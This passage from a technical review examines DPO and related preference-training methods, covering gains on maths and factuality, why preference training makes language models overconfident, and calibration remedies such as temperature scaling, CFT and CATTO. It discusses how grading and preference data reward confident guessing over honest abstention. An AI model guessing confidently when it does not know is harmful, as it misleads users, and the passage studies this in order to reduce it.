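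There are two reasons to be cautious about the reversal. First, a programming error gave repeated runs the same data order, so they produced identical models. Li fixed the error and repeated the runs at 1.5B and 3B, but the 7B figures amount to one run per method. Second, the settings may have put SimPO at a disadvantage. With Li's β of 0.1 and γ of 0.5, the chosen response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected response's by 5 to reach the target margin. In the worked example above, with β = 2 and γ = 1, a lead of 0.5 is enough.

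Li also compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5B parameters, using five runs each, and found none significantly better. Li concludes that the choice of loss changes scores by about one point. The data support a weaker conclusion, because a test with five runs per method could easily have missed real differences. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, and this difference failed only a strict significance threshold that corrects for the number of comparisons.

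What the models learned from GSM8K mostly did not transfer to other benchmarks, where the differences between methods almost vanished. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, all five 1.5B models that Li tested scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. On three general benchmarks, no trained model's average differed by more than 0.3 points from the untrained model's 59.3%.

### Solving the same problems more often

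*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer view of consistency because it sampled four attempts per problem. Its models translate a problem into a formal logic program, run it through the Z3 solver, and revise the program when the result looks wrong. For SFT, the team used a teacher model's attempts that reached the correct answer with a meaningful solver result. DPO then trained the models to prefer these attempts over failed ones and over correct ones with weak formal support.

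Across 37 benchmarks and 7,254 problems, the 4B model's pass^4 rose from 64.1% to 89.2% with SFT and to 91.7% with DPO. Its pass@4 rose from 97.0% to 99.5% with SFT and to 99.8% with DPO. The SFT and DPO models both solved 7,213 of the problems at least once, while 25 were solved only by the DPO model and 8 only by the SFT model. DPO therefore added almost nothing to the set of problems the model could solve, but it made the model somewhat more reliable at solving them.

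Most of the improvement came before DPO, and part of it was a kind of format compliance. SFT cut the share of solver calls that ended in an error from 41.3% to 19.1%, and the share was 19.0% after DPO. Even the small gain in consistency may not need preference pairs. On five harder benchmarks, Ganguly and colleagues replaced the DPO stage with more SFT, using the same amount of compute. Pass^4 rose from 40.9% to 44.0% with extra SFT and to 43.9% with DPO. Average accuracy was slightly higher with DPO, at 60.3% against 59.1%.

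*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) reports an even smaller gain. Feng and Yang trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy was 89.87% with SFT, 90.05% with SFT followed by DPO, and 89.46% with DPO alone, with one run each.

The mathematics explains why the three are so close. The task has two labels, and Feng and Yang write their preference loss without a reference model. If the model gives the correct label probability q, the loss is

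$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

With β = 1, this equals −log q, the SFT loss. Their β of 0.2 changes the weight of each example, but a pair of labels gives no more information than the correct label alone.

A rejected response can add information when there are many ways to be wrong. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024, *PORT*) took correct solution steps from GSM8K and made rejected versions by replacing the digits at random. The 11-billion-parameter Falcon2's accuracy was 54.7% before training, 55.4% after SFT on the correct steps, and 58.9% after DPO. On AQuA, a harder algebra test that was not used in training, accuracy was 30.7% after SFT and 35.0% after DPO, a difference of only 11 answers out of 254. The pairs are unlikely to have taught the model new mathematics, because the chosen steps were the same ones used in SFT. They probably reduced its errors in copying and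 calculating numbers.

### Ranking responses by their facts

Maths problems test skill more than memory. The first well-known attempt to use DPO for factual accuracy came from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, who wanted to avoid human fact-checking, which costs about $2,000 for 505 short biographies. They had 7-billion-parameter Llama models write ten biographies each of 296 well-known people, and used GPT-3.5 to split every biography into single claims. They then scored the claims in one of two ways:

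- **Checked claims.** A small model judged whether Wikipedia supported each claim. The biography's score was the share of supported claims.
- **Model confidence.** GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?". Llama-1 answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The biography's score was the average.

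The team made a preference pair from every two biographies of the same person, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen response. Ten biographies give 45 pairs, minus any ties. They did the same with answers to medical questions.

The test biographies covered 59 other people. After DPO on pairs ranked by an automated fact checker, the average Llama-2 biography had 17.1 correct and 2.0 incorrect claims, compared with 12.2 and 5.2 after SFT. The same checker produced these counts, so a model could in principle have learned to score well on it without becoming more accurate. A human check on the Llama-1 models makes that less likely, since people rated 58% of claims correct after SFT and 85% after DPO.

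For Llama-1, the confidence method cut incorrect facts per biography by about three quarters, from 12.2 to 2.9, but it also cut correct facts by about a quarter, from 13.8 to 10.6. This resembles abstention on individual claims, which lowers risk but also lowers coverage. On medical questions, the method raised Llama-1's share of correct facts only slightly, from 63.0% to 64.2%.

*FLAME* (2024) developed the approach further. It used factuality pairs only for instructions that ask for facts, alongside ordinary pairs for following instructions well.

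### When the rejected answer is correct

Yamamoto and Kawahara (*Style-Debiased DPO*, 2026) studied facts that a model had only just learned. They first continued pretraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 articles from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. This raised the model's accuracy on questions about the articles, answered without access to the text, from 41.2% to 56.2%. They then built preference pairs with a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

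About two thirds of the rejected answers were correct and differed from the reference answers only in style, mainly by being longer. DPO still lowers the probability of these answers, which also lowers the probability of knowledge the model has just acquired.

Style-debiased DPO reverses those pairs. Another language model judges whether each rejected answer is factually right. If p is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer and m is the margin, the loss for one pair is

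$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(\beta m) & \text{if the rejected answer is wrong}\\[2pt] -w\,\log\sigma(-\beta m) & \text{if it is right}\end{cases}\qquad w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The weight w makes the two groups cancel each other's effect on style. For example, if 100 of 300 pairs have a wrong rejected answer, p is 1/3 and w is 1/2. If every pair has the same difference in style, the 100 ordinary pairs push the model towards the reference style with a total strength of 100, and the 200 reversed pairs push it back with a strength of 200 × 1/2 = 100, leaving only the factual differences. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, when all margins are zero.

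The full method adds a penalty if a correct rejected answer becomes less likely than it was before training. It also leaves the end-of-text token out of the loss, because the reversed pairs otherwise taught the model not to stop writing.

The table shows percentage accuracy on QuALITY when all methods used the same learning rate. SamPO is a variant of DPO that reduces the influence of length by counting the same number of tokens from both responses.

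| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| DPO | 56.0 | 54.6 |
| IPO | 55.7 | 46.0 |
| KTO | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| SamPO | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2 | 58.0 |

Style-debiased DPO's lead is less secure than it looks. Over three runs, the method averaged 58.6% at its best checkpoint but only 56.8% at the end of training, which is close to the score without preference training and below where SamPO's single run ended. Yamamoto and Kawahara also tried IPO, KTO and SamPO at only one learning rate. Style-debiased DPO reached only 56.6% when they doubled the rate, so the choice of learning rate matters about as much as the differences in the table. IPO's drop to 46.0% suggests that the shared rate was too high for it.

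The prompt asked the models to reason before answering, but by the end of training the KTO and SamPO models wrote only two words, and the model without preference training wrote 28 on average. The style-debiased DPO model wrote about 200 words at its best checkpoint and usually recalled the story before choosing an option. This probably explains some of its advantage. The reversed pairs encourage it by making the model's long answers more likely.

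The second test, AToKE, covers facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer played for in a given year. It compares style-debiased DPO only with ordinary DPO and with no preference training. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 88.5% after continued pretraining, but ordinary DPO lowered it to 73.8% and style-debiased DPO raised it to 98.2%. Ordinary DPO lowered accuracy most where most of the rejected answers were correct. Qwen3-8B, for which 87% of rejected answers were correct, fell from 84.4% to 48.5%, while Gemma4-E2B, for which 27% were correct, lost only about a point. The differences between the methods are much larger than on QuALITY and appear in all three models, though each result comes from a single run and a language model did the grading.

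### Bringing out knowledge or adding it

Yamamoto and Kawahara describe accuracy as a product:

$$P(\text{correct})=P(\text{stored})\times P(\text{produced}\mid\text{stored})$$

In their view, continued pretraining raises the first factor and preference training raises the second. The math of DPO gives a reason to expect this, because its ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities and so helps most where the right answer is already fairly likely. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 148. An answer that starts at 40% then rises to 99%, but one that starts at 0.1% reaches only 13%.

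The best evidence is the biography experiment, because the people in the test did not appear in the training pairs. Learning to prefer accurate biographies of Mary Wollstonecraft can't teach a model where someone else was born, so the improvement on new people must come from facts the model already had or from a habit of making safer claims. With Llama-1 and the confidence method, even the labels came from the model's own answers.

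Yamamoto and Kawahara's own evidence is weaker. They argue that the gain cannot come from new facts in the reference answers, because DPO used the same answers and did not improve. But DPO can make chosen responses less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement, so its failure does not rule out new facts as a source of the gain. Their AToKE pairs also restate the tested facts. On Gemma4-E2B, where most rejected answers were wrong, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 91.6%, and some of that gain could come from learning new facts.

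The source of the chosen responses largely determines what preference training can add to a model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, distinguishes "support expansion", in which a model starts to produce behaviour it almost never produced before, from "policy reshaping", which makes some of its existing behaviours more likely and others less likely. It classes preference training on fixed pairs as mostly reshaping, except when the chosen responses come from a much stronger model.

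*TaoSR1* (2025) uses both kinds of data to train a model that judges whether products match a shopper's search. Before DPO, the model was right 67.4% of the time with one attempt, and 81.7% of the time it was right at least once in five attempts. When at least one attempt had succeeded, the model's own correct response became the chosen one, so DPO could only make an existing ability more reliable. When every attempt had failed, the chosen response came from an outside source, so the pair included something the model had not managed to produce.

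The claim therefore holds well for pairs made from a model's own responses, but it is not a general property of the DPO loss. None of these experiments tested it directly by putting new facts only in the preference pairs, asking the model about them, and comparing the results with SFT on the same facts.

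## Why can ordinary preference training make a model overconfident?

After pretraining, a language model's token confidence is usually fairly well calibrated, because the pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. For example, if 70% of the passages that answer a question give one answer and 30% give another, the model minimises the loss by giving those answers probabilities of 70% and 30%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof and measurements that support this. Preference training changes the data and the loss, and either change can make a model overconfident.

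### Why a guess can beat an honest abstention

Preference data may favour wrong answers over abstentions because people prefer them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with responses from an AI system. The responses were correct answers, plausible falsehoods, or refusals such as "I am unable to answer that question". On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was about 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for false ones and between 1.2 and 1.9 for refusals. Participants had some sense of which answers were false, since they rated them 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, but they were still more satisfied with them than with refusals.

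Giving a short reason for the refusal, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction from 1.2 to 1.9 among people who saw two refusals but made no significant difference among people who saw four.

If a developer turned these ratings into preference pairs, the false answer would be the chosen response and the refusal the rejected one. Nahar and colleagues warn that RLHF could teach models to guess in this way, but they did not train a model to test this. Their participants also rated responses one at a time instead of comparing two, and every question had a known answer, so a refusal was never the best possible response. Overall ratings of the system did not differ significantly between people who saw refusals and people who saw none. However, preference datasets usually record judgements of single responses, so they would include people's dislike of each refusal but not their overall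 rating of the system.

In RLHF, the reward model can add its own bias toward high-confidence responses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier research which found that reward models often score these responses higher, whether or not the responses are correct.

Tests create a similar incentive, as OpenAI argues. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, while an abstention earns nothing, so even a random guess at someone's birthday is worth making. With a penalty of L points for each wrong answer, the average score for a guess becomes

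$$p-L(1-p)$$

which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The break-even point is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues used this rule to test four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. Each prompt stated the scoring rule. At both the 75% and 90% thresholds, all four models scored below zero, the score they would have received for answering nothing. At the 75% threshold, this means that each model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer. The result shows that finished models can be overconfident, but it doesn't show which stage of training is responsible, because these models went through many kinds.

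Right-or-wrong grading can enter preference training in two ways. First, developers use benchmarks graded this way to choose between datasets, training methods and versions of a model, which favours versions that guess. Second, a developer who builds preference pairs with an ordinary answer key will count "I don't know" as incorrect, so it can appear only as a rejected response, and training on those pairs can only discourage abstention.

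### How the DPO loss raises confidence

Better pairs could fix these problems with the data. But DPO can raise token confidence even if every chosen response is correct. The loss for one pair is −log σ(βm), where m is the margin. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial m}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The function σ is positive for every finite number, so this derivative is always negative. Widening the margin therefore lowers the loss at least a little, however wide the margin already is.

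The SFT loss also keeps falling until the probability of the target answer reaches 100%, but DPO and SFT differ in how quickly the pressure fades. The two losses are easy to compare on a question with two possible one-word answers that the reference model considers equally likely, because the margin is then the logarithm of the odds between them. For such a question, the table shows how much of the initial pressure on the margin remains as the model grows more confident, with β = 0.1 for DPO.

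| Probability of chosen answer | Margin | Pressure left, SFT | Pressure left, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 2.9 | 10% | 85% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2% | 77% |
| 99.998% | 11 | 0.003% | 50% |

By the time the model is 95% confident, SFT's push toward higher confidence has mostly faded, while DPO's has weakened very little. With a higher β, DPO's push fades sooner, and at β = 1 the two columns would be identical.

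*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes the same problem by comparing the SFT and DPO losses. SFT fits the probabilities of the answers themselves, while DPO fits the probability that one response beats another. A model can get that second probability right while its own output probabilities become far too extreme.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the derivative to facts the model does not know. Their theorem covers two answers that the reference model gives the same very low probability. Training keeps widening the margin between them, but the model has no stored fact to help it choose. They argue that the model therefore lowers the loss by raising one answer's score until its probability approaches 100%.

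The theorem shows the direction in which training pushes a model, but not how far a real training run pushes it. A run with a finite number of steps ends at a finite margin, which may be small. The margin can also grow because the rejected answer becomes less likely, even if the chosen answer becomes no more likely. The theorem covers only questions in the training pairs, so only experiments can show whether a model also becomes overconfident on other questions.

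### Confident errors before and after post-training

Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and things, and the rest from TriviaQA. They measured token confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and counted confident errors, defined here as wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. For example, Qwen3-8B placed the Battle of Waterloo in France with 98.9% confidence. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 98.6% were real mistakes rather than scoring faults.

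The table shows the number of confident errors before and after instruction tuning. The fourth column, calculated from the published counts, gives the error rate among answers with at least 95% confidence.

| Model | Confident errors | Increase | Share wrong at 95%+ confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 14× | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 35× | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
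| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 16× | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 10× | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 20× | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of the answers in this range. All five base models meet that standard, and none of the instruction-tuned models do. The rise in the number of errors overstates the change, because the tuned models also gave many more correct confident answers. Qwen3-8B made 35 times as many confident errors after tuning because it gave 3.6 times as many confident answers, and those answers were about 10 times as likely to be wrong.

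Sampling more answers does not reliably expose confident errors. When the team resampled the tuned Mistral-7B's confident errors with some randomness, 68.4% produced the same wrong answer. Agreement among ten samples separated confident errors from confident correct answers with an AUROC of 0.535, barely better than chance.

Three of the paper's tables show confident errors rising at least sevenfold for every model, but the tables disagree on the exact figures, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. The increase for Qwen3-8B is 35-fold in the main comparison but 10-fold in a later one. Accuracy falls by 8 to 11 points after tuning in the main comparison, but rises for the same models in a breakdown by benchmark.

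That format explains part of the increase. The base models received a plain prompt with two worked examples, while the tuned models received the question inside the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Huang and colleagues therefore retested three tuned models without the markers.

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
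| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The paper attributes most of the overconfidence to changes in the models' weights, but its numbers do not support this very well. Without the chat format, about half of the increase in overconfidence disappeared for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The plain prompt in the paper's appendix also lacks the two worked examples that the base models saw, so the comparison is not exact. The tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the format is not the whole explanation. Training may also cause the format's effect, since it teaches a model to respond to the format's markers.

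### What each training stage adds

Comparing a base model with a released chat model cannot isolate the effect of preference training, because developers also use SFT and often reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a finer comparison because its developers published a checkpoint from every stage. Huang and colleagues tested all the checkpoints of its Llama-3.1-8B version on the same 22,267 questions.

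| Stage | Confident errors | Added by this stage | Share wrong at 95%+ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | – | 4% |
| SFT | 258 | 195 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 363 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 231 | 13% |

Confident errors rose fourfold during SFT, 2.4-fold during DPO, and another 37% in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. DPO produced the largest absolute increase, but overconfidence grew at every stage, so it is not specific to the DPO loss. Answers stayed at about three tokens, so differences in length do not explain the trend. Because each stage used different data, these results don't separate the effect of the DPO loss from that of the preference pairs.

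In a second series, which leads from Mistral-7B to the chat model Zephyr, the increase in confident errors at the DPO stage was much larger than in the first series, but it is mostly a result of the 95% threshold and is weak evidence of what DPO does. The base model made 186 confident errors, which fell to 13 after SFT and rose 50-fold to 655 after DPO. The count after SFT was low because the model answered in sentences of about ten tokens instead of three, and the many possible wordings of a sentence lower its average token probability. At a threshold of 80%, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

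### Repeating DPO on the same pairs

The most direct evidence on DPO comes from a training run that Huang and colleagues controlled themselves. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already made 1,615 confident errors, for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset.

| Epoch | Accuracy | Confident errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
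| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 0.324 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 0.354 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.410 |

Between the first and eighth epochs, confident errors rose by nearly half while accuracy fell by almost four points. At the start of an answer, the average gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens grew from 3.61 to 4.38, which corresponds to the odds rising from about 37 to 1 to about 80 to 1. Only one of the 22,267 test questions overlapped with the training pairs, so the overconfidence spread to questions outside the training data, a step the theorem leaves open.

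However, the size of the calibration loss is in doubt, because elsewhere the paper gives an ECE of 0.357 before any training and about 0.377 after one epoch of the same training. If 0.377 is the right starting point for the table, ECE rose by only 0.014 by the eighth epoch, rather than 0.109.

Temperature scaling could fairly easily repair a rise in ECE alone, but not a loss in how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. There is some evidence that DPO weakens this ranking. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, the AUROC of token confidence was 0.612 before DPO and 0.564 after it. However, Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning usually improved the ranking across all answers.

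The first epoch added only 15 confident errors across more than 22,000 questions. Developers usually run DPO for only a few epochs, so the ten-epoch run is closer to a stress test than to normal practice. But each epoch here had only 187 training steps, and a single epoch on a large dataset can have as many steps as all ten epochs did here, though a model overfits less easily to new pairs than to repeated ones.

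As expected, the model made fewer confident errors when β was higher. After one epoch, it made 1,701 with β = 0.05, 1,630 with β = 0.1 and 1,595 with β = 0.2, the last slightly fewer than before training.

SimPO, which has no reference model to limit how far training moves the model, did worse than DPO after one epoch on the same pairs.

| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | ECE | Gap between top two tokens |
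|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 1,615 | 0.357 | 3.61 |
| DPO | 47.1% | 1,641 | 0.378 | 3.92 |
| SimPO | 45.4% | 1,687 | 0.390 | 3.80 |

SimPO's constant γ shifts the point at which the pressure to widen the margin starts to fade, but it doesn't cap the margin, because the gradient never reaches zero here either. The fall in accuracy is clearer than the difference in confident errors between the two methods, which is only 46 errors, or 0.2% of the questions, and comes from one run of each.

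SimPO made more confident errors than DPO even though the gap between its top two tokens was smaller. Replacing UltraFeedback with pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset reduced the largest margin on the training pairs from 37 to 9, but confident errors rose from 1,630 to 1,718. If wide margins were the only cause, there should have been fewer confident errors in both cases. The content of the pairs probably matters as well.

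Qwen3-8B is another exception, since the gap between its top two tokens stayed at about 2.2 during DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's high initial uncertainty, but their theorem predicts that the margin will keep growing on pairs where the reference model is uncertain. The theorem may still hold for very long training, but it does not predict which models become overconfident in a run of realistic length. The experiments on Mistral support a narrower claim, that repeated DPO on a small dataset can make confident errors more common. They also give a reason to try the remedy Huang and colleagues propose, limiting the margin.

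### Missing its own mistakes

Overconfidence can also show up when a model checks its own work. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to solve school maths problems from GSM8K and then mark each of its answers PASS or FAIL. They used DPO to train one copy of the model to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones, and another to prefer correct verdicts over incorrect ones. Both runs used adapters and lasted one epoch, or about 119 steps.

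| Model | Accuracy | Own errors marked FAIL | Correct answers marked FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on verdicts | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

Training the model with DPO on solutions made it more accurate but worse at detecting its remaining errors. The second result is more surprising because this copy was trained to check answers and still caught fewer mistakes.

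These percentages are based on small numbers of errors. Nikazad and Ramanujan tested the first two models on 350 problems and the third on 250. The models caught 40 of 59 errors before DPO, 21 of 47 after DPO on solutions, and 19 of 41 after DPO on verdicts. Chance alone is unlikely to explain drops this large, but the true drops could be much smaller or larger.

The errors left for the model trained on solutions might also have been harder to find, if training had removed the obvious ones. This can explain only part of the drop. Even if the original model had caught all 12 of the errors that training removed, it would still have caught 28 of the remaining 47, or 60%, well above the trained model's 44.7%.

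After training, both models marked fewer answers FAIL, whether the answers were right or wrong, which is what a general rise in confidence would produce. But the reliability of their FAIL verdicts changed in opposite directions. Before training, 51% of the answers marked FAIL were actually wrong. This fell to 40% after DPO on solutions and rose to 68% after DPO on verdicts. The model trained on verdicts may have marked fewer answers FAIL because most of the answers it judged in training were correct, which would have made PASS the chosen verdict more often than FAIL.

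Nikazad and Ramanujan caution that the drop may be an artefact of their training set-up. They tested one model on one kind of problem, and they measured the model's verdict in words rather than its token confidence. Still, their result shows that a single epoch can change how a model judges its own answers. In the Mistral experiment, by contrast, the first epoch barely changed the number of confident errors.

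## Can a changed training objective keep confidence reliable?

The cheapest remedy for overconfidence leaves the training objective alone. Temperature scaling corrects a finished model with a single fitted number T. If $z_i$ is the raw score of option i, the corrected probability is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The developer chooses the temperature by trying different values on labelled questions the model did not train on and keeping the one with the lowest loss or ECE.

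With two options and T = 3, a confidence of 99% becomes 82%, and 95% becomes 73%. This works well if the model is overconfident to a similar degree everywhere. But the top-ranked option never changes, so accuracy stays the same. The ranking of the answers by confidence barely changes either, so a filter that withholds the least confident fifth would withhold almost the same answers as before. A confidence cut-off does become more meaningful, because answers at 75% confidence are now right about 75% of the time.

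One temperature also can't calibrate a model on two subjects that need different corrections. Suppose a model is 99% confident in all its answers on geography and medicine, but 95% of the geography answers are right and only 70% of the medical ones. Any temperature that corrects one subject leaves the other miscalibrated. A new training objective would be worth the extra effort if it separated right answers from wrong ones better, or if its corrections still worked on unfamiliar questions.

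### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trained models on labelled multiple-choice questions after preference training, because developers often have only the finished model. They blame these models' overconfidence on "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that matched their preferences would give it 70% of the pair's combined probability, but preference training tends to push that share higher. They think the same tendency makes a model put nearly all its probability on one of the options A to D, whether or not that option is correct.

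Their theory defines a* as the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero, which is perfect calibration. Models with accuracy below a* are in the "calibratable" regime and can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy, while models above it are in the "non-calibratable" regime and must have some calibration error. In both regimes, a well-trained model's ECE should be at most twice the distance between its accuracy and a*. If a* is 60%, a well-trained model with 55% accuracy could have an ECE anywhere from 0 to 10 points, while one with 65% accuracy would have an ECE above zero but no higher than 10.

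The division into two regimes is of limited use. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows a* for a real model. The bounds also assume that a model can represent any probability distribution. Such a model could answer every question correctly with 100% confidence, so a* would be 100% and no model could exceed it. Accuracy also doesn't prevent a low score on the usual ECE, which covers only the chosen answer. A model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident has an ECE of zero. The two regimes are best read as a rough warning that training hard for accuracy can harm calibration.

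Xiao and colleagues propose one procedure for each regime. Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) trains the model to produce the correct letter. Despite its name, the version they report is ordinary SFT with no calibration term. It can still improve calibration because the SFT loss, like the pretraining loss, is lowest when the model's confidence matches how often it is right. This stops working once the model has memorised the training answers, because it is then right on every training question and the loss is lowest at 100% confidence.

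Regularised CFT (RCFT) also trains the model on the text of the questions, which raised accuracy much more, and adds a penalty for miscalibration. In each epoch, the program sorts the training questions into bins by confidence and calculates the accuracy in each bin. If answers with 80% to 90% confidence are right 65% of the time, 65% becomes the target for the top option on all of those questions, and the other options share the remaining 35%. The penalty is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and these targets.

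The team trained adapters for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, which cover general knowledge, medicine and elementary science. The table gives the ECE in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for 2,000 other questions from the same datasets, and the second is for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in training.

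| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5 / 12.1 | 11.3 / 6.8 | 2.4 / 6.9 | 9.0 / 8.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 / 8.5 | 6.0 / 2.2 | 3.8 / 3.3 | 4.7 / 6.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.6 / 13.3 | 6.7 / 11.6 | 5.4 / 2.3 | 9.9 / 7.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 / 13.2 | 8.0 / 9.9 | 6.5 / 4.2 | 9.8 / 7.3 |

On the familiar datasets, CFT had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for every model, but the difference was large only for Llama and between 1 and 2 points for the other three. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did as well as CFT for Llama and better for Vicuna, but it barely helped OLMo, while CFT removed most of OLMo's calibration error. So the gains from changing the weights can sometimes carry over to new questions when the gains from fitting a single temperature do not.

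Temperature scaling does better than CFT on class-wise ECE, which checks the probabilities of all four options instead of only the chosen one. On the familiar datasets, its class-wise ECE was lower for all four models. For OLMo, it was 3.6 points, compared with 8.0 for CFT. Ordinary ECE is more relevant to deciding whether to trust the model's answer.

CFT had few side effects. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points on the familiar datasets, and GPT-4 preferred the new models' chat responses over those of the original models in 46% to 62% of comparisons.

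RCFT's results are harder to believe. Llama's accuracy on the familiar datasets rose from 62.3% to 83.4%, an unusually large gain from training on 3,000 questions. On ARC-Challenge, RCFT was no more accurate than CFT. Some of the test questions may have closely resembled the training questions.

The calibration penalty, the distinctive part of RCFT, also made little difference at the recommended strength when Xiao and colleagues trained the same models with and without it.

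| Model | ECE without penalty | ECE with penalty | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 8.8 | 9.0 | 89.6% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.2 | 4.7 | 83.2% | 60.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10.0 | 9.9 | 88.5% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.8 | 9.8 | 90.9% | 83.0% |

Only Vicuna became better calibrated, and it lost 23 points of accuracy. For the others, the penalty seems to have lowered confidence and accuracy by similar amounts, leaving the gap between them unchanged. A weaker penalty made the ECE worse for all four models, and a stronger one cut accuracy below 50%. A likely reason is that the targets come from accuracy on the training questions, which rises above accuracy on new questions as the model learns the answers.

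### Testing the CATTO loss

CFT and RCFT repair a model after preference training. In *CATTO*, Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the damage by adding a calibration loss to DPO. At each position in a response, let c be the probability of the model's most likely token, and let Z be 1 if that token is correct and 0 otherwise. They start from the average of |c − Z|, which they prove is an upper bound on the model's ECE, and conclude that lowering this average will bring confidence into line with accuracy.

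The bound is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. If the model is right with probability 0.7, the expected absolute loss is

$$0.7(1-c)+0.3c=0.7-0.4c$$

The expected absolute loss keeps falling as confidence rises, so it is lowest at c = 1 rather than at the true probability, c = 0.7. A model that minimised this loss would be completely confident whenever it was more likely right than wrong. The table compares the absolute loss with the squared loss behind the Brier score, which is lowest in expectation when confidence equals the probability of being correct.

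| Confidence, with 70% accuracy | ECE | Absolute loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

As the absolute loss falls from 0.42 to 0.30, the ECE rises from zero until it meets the bound.

The loss that Parikh and colleagues actually used differs slightly, because Z jumps between 0 and 1 and provides no gradient. They replaced it with a smooth surrogate,

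$$\tilde z=\sigma(p^*-\bar p)$$

where $p^*$ is the probability of the correct token and $\bar p$ is that of its strongest competitor. The difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so the surrogate always lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. For one position, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}=\tilde z(1-c)+(1-\tilde z)c$$

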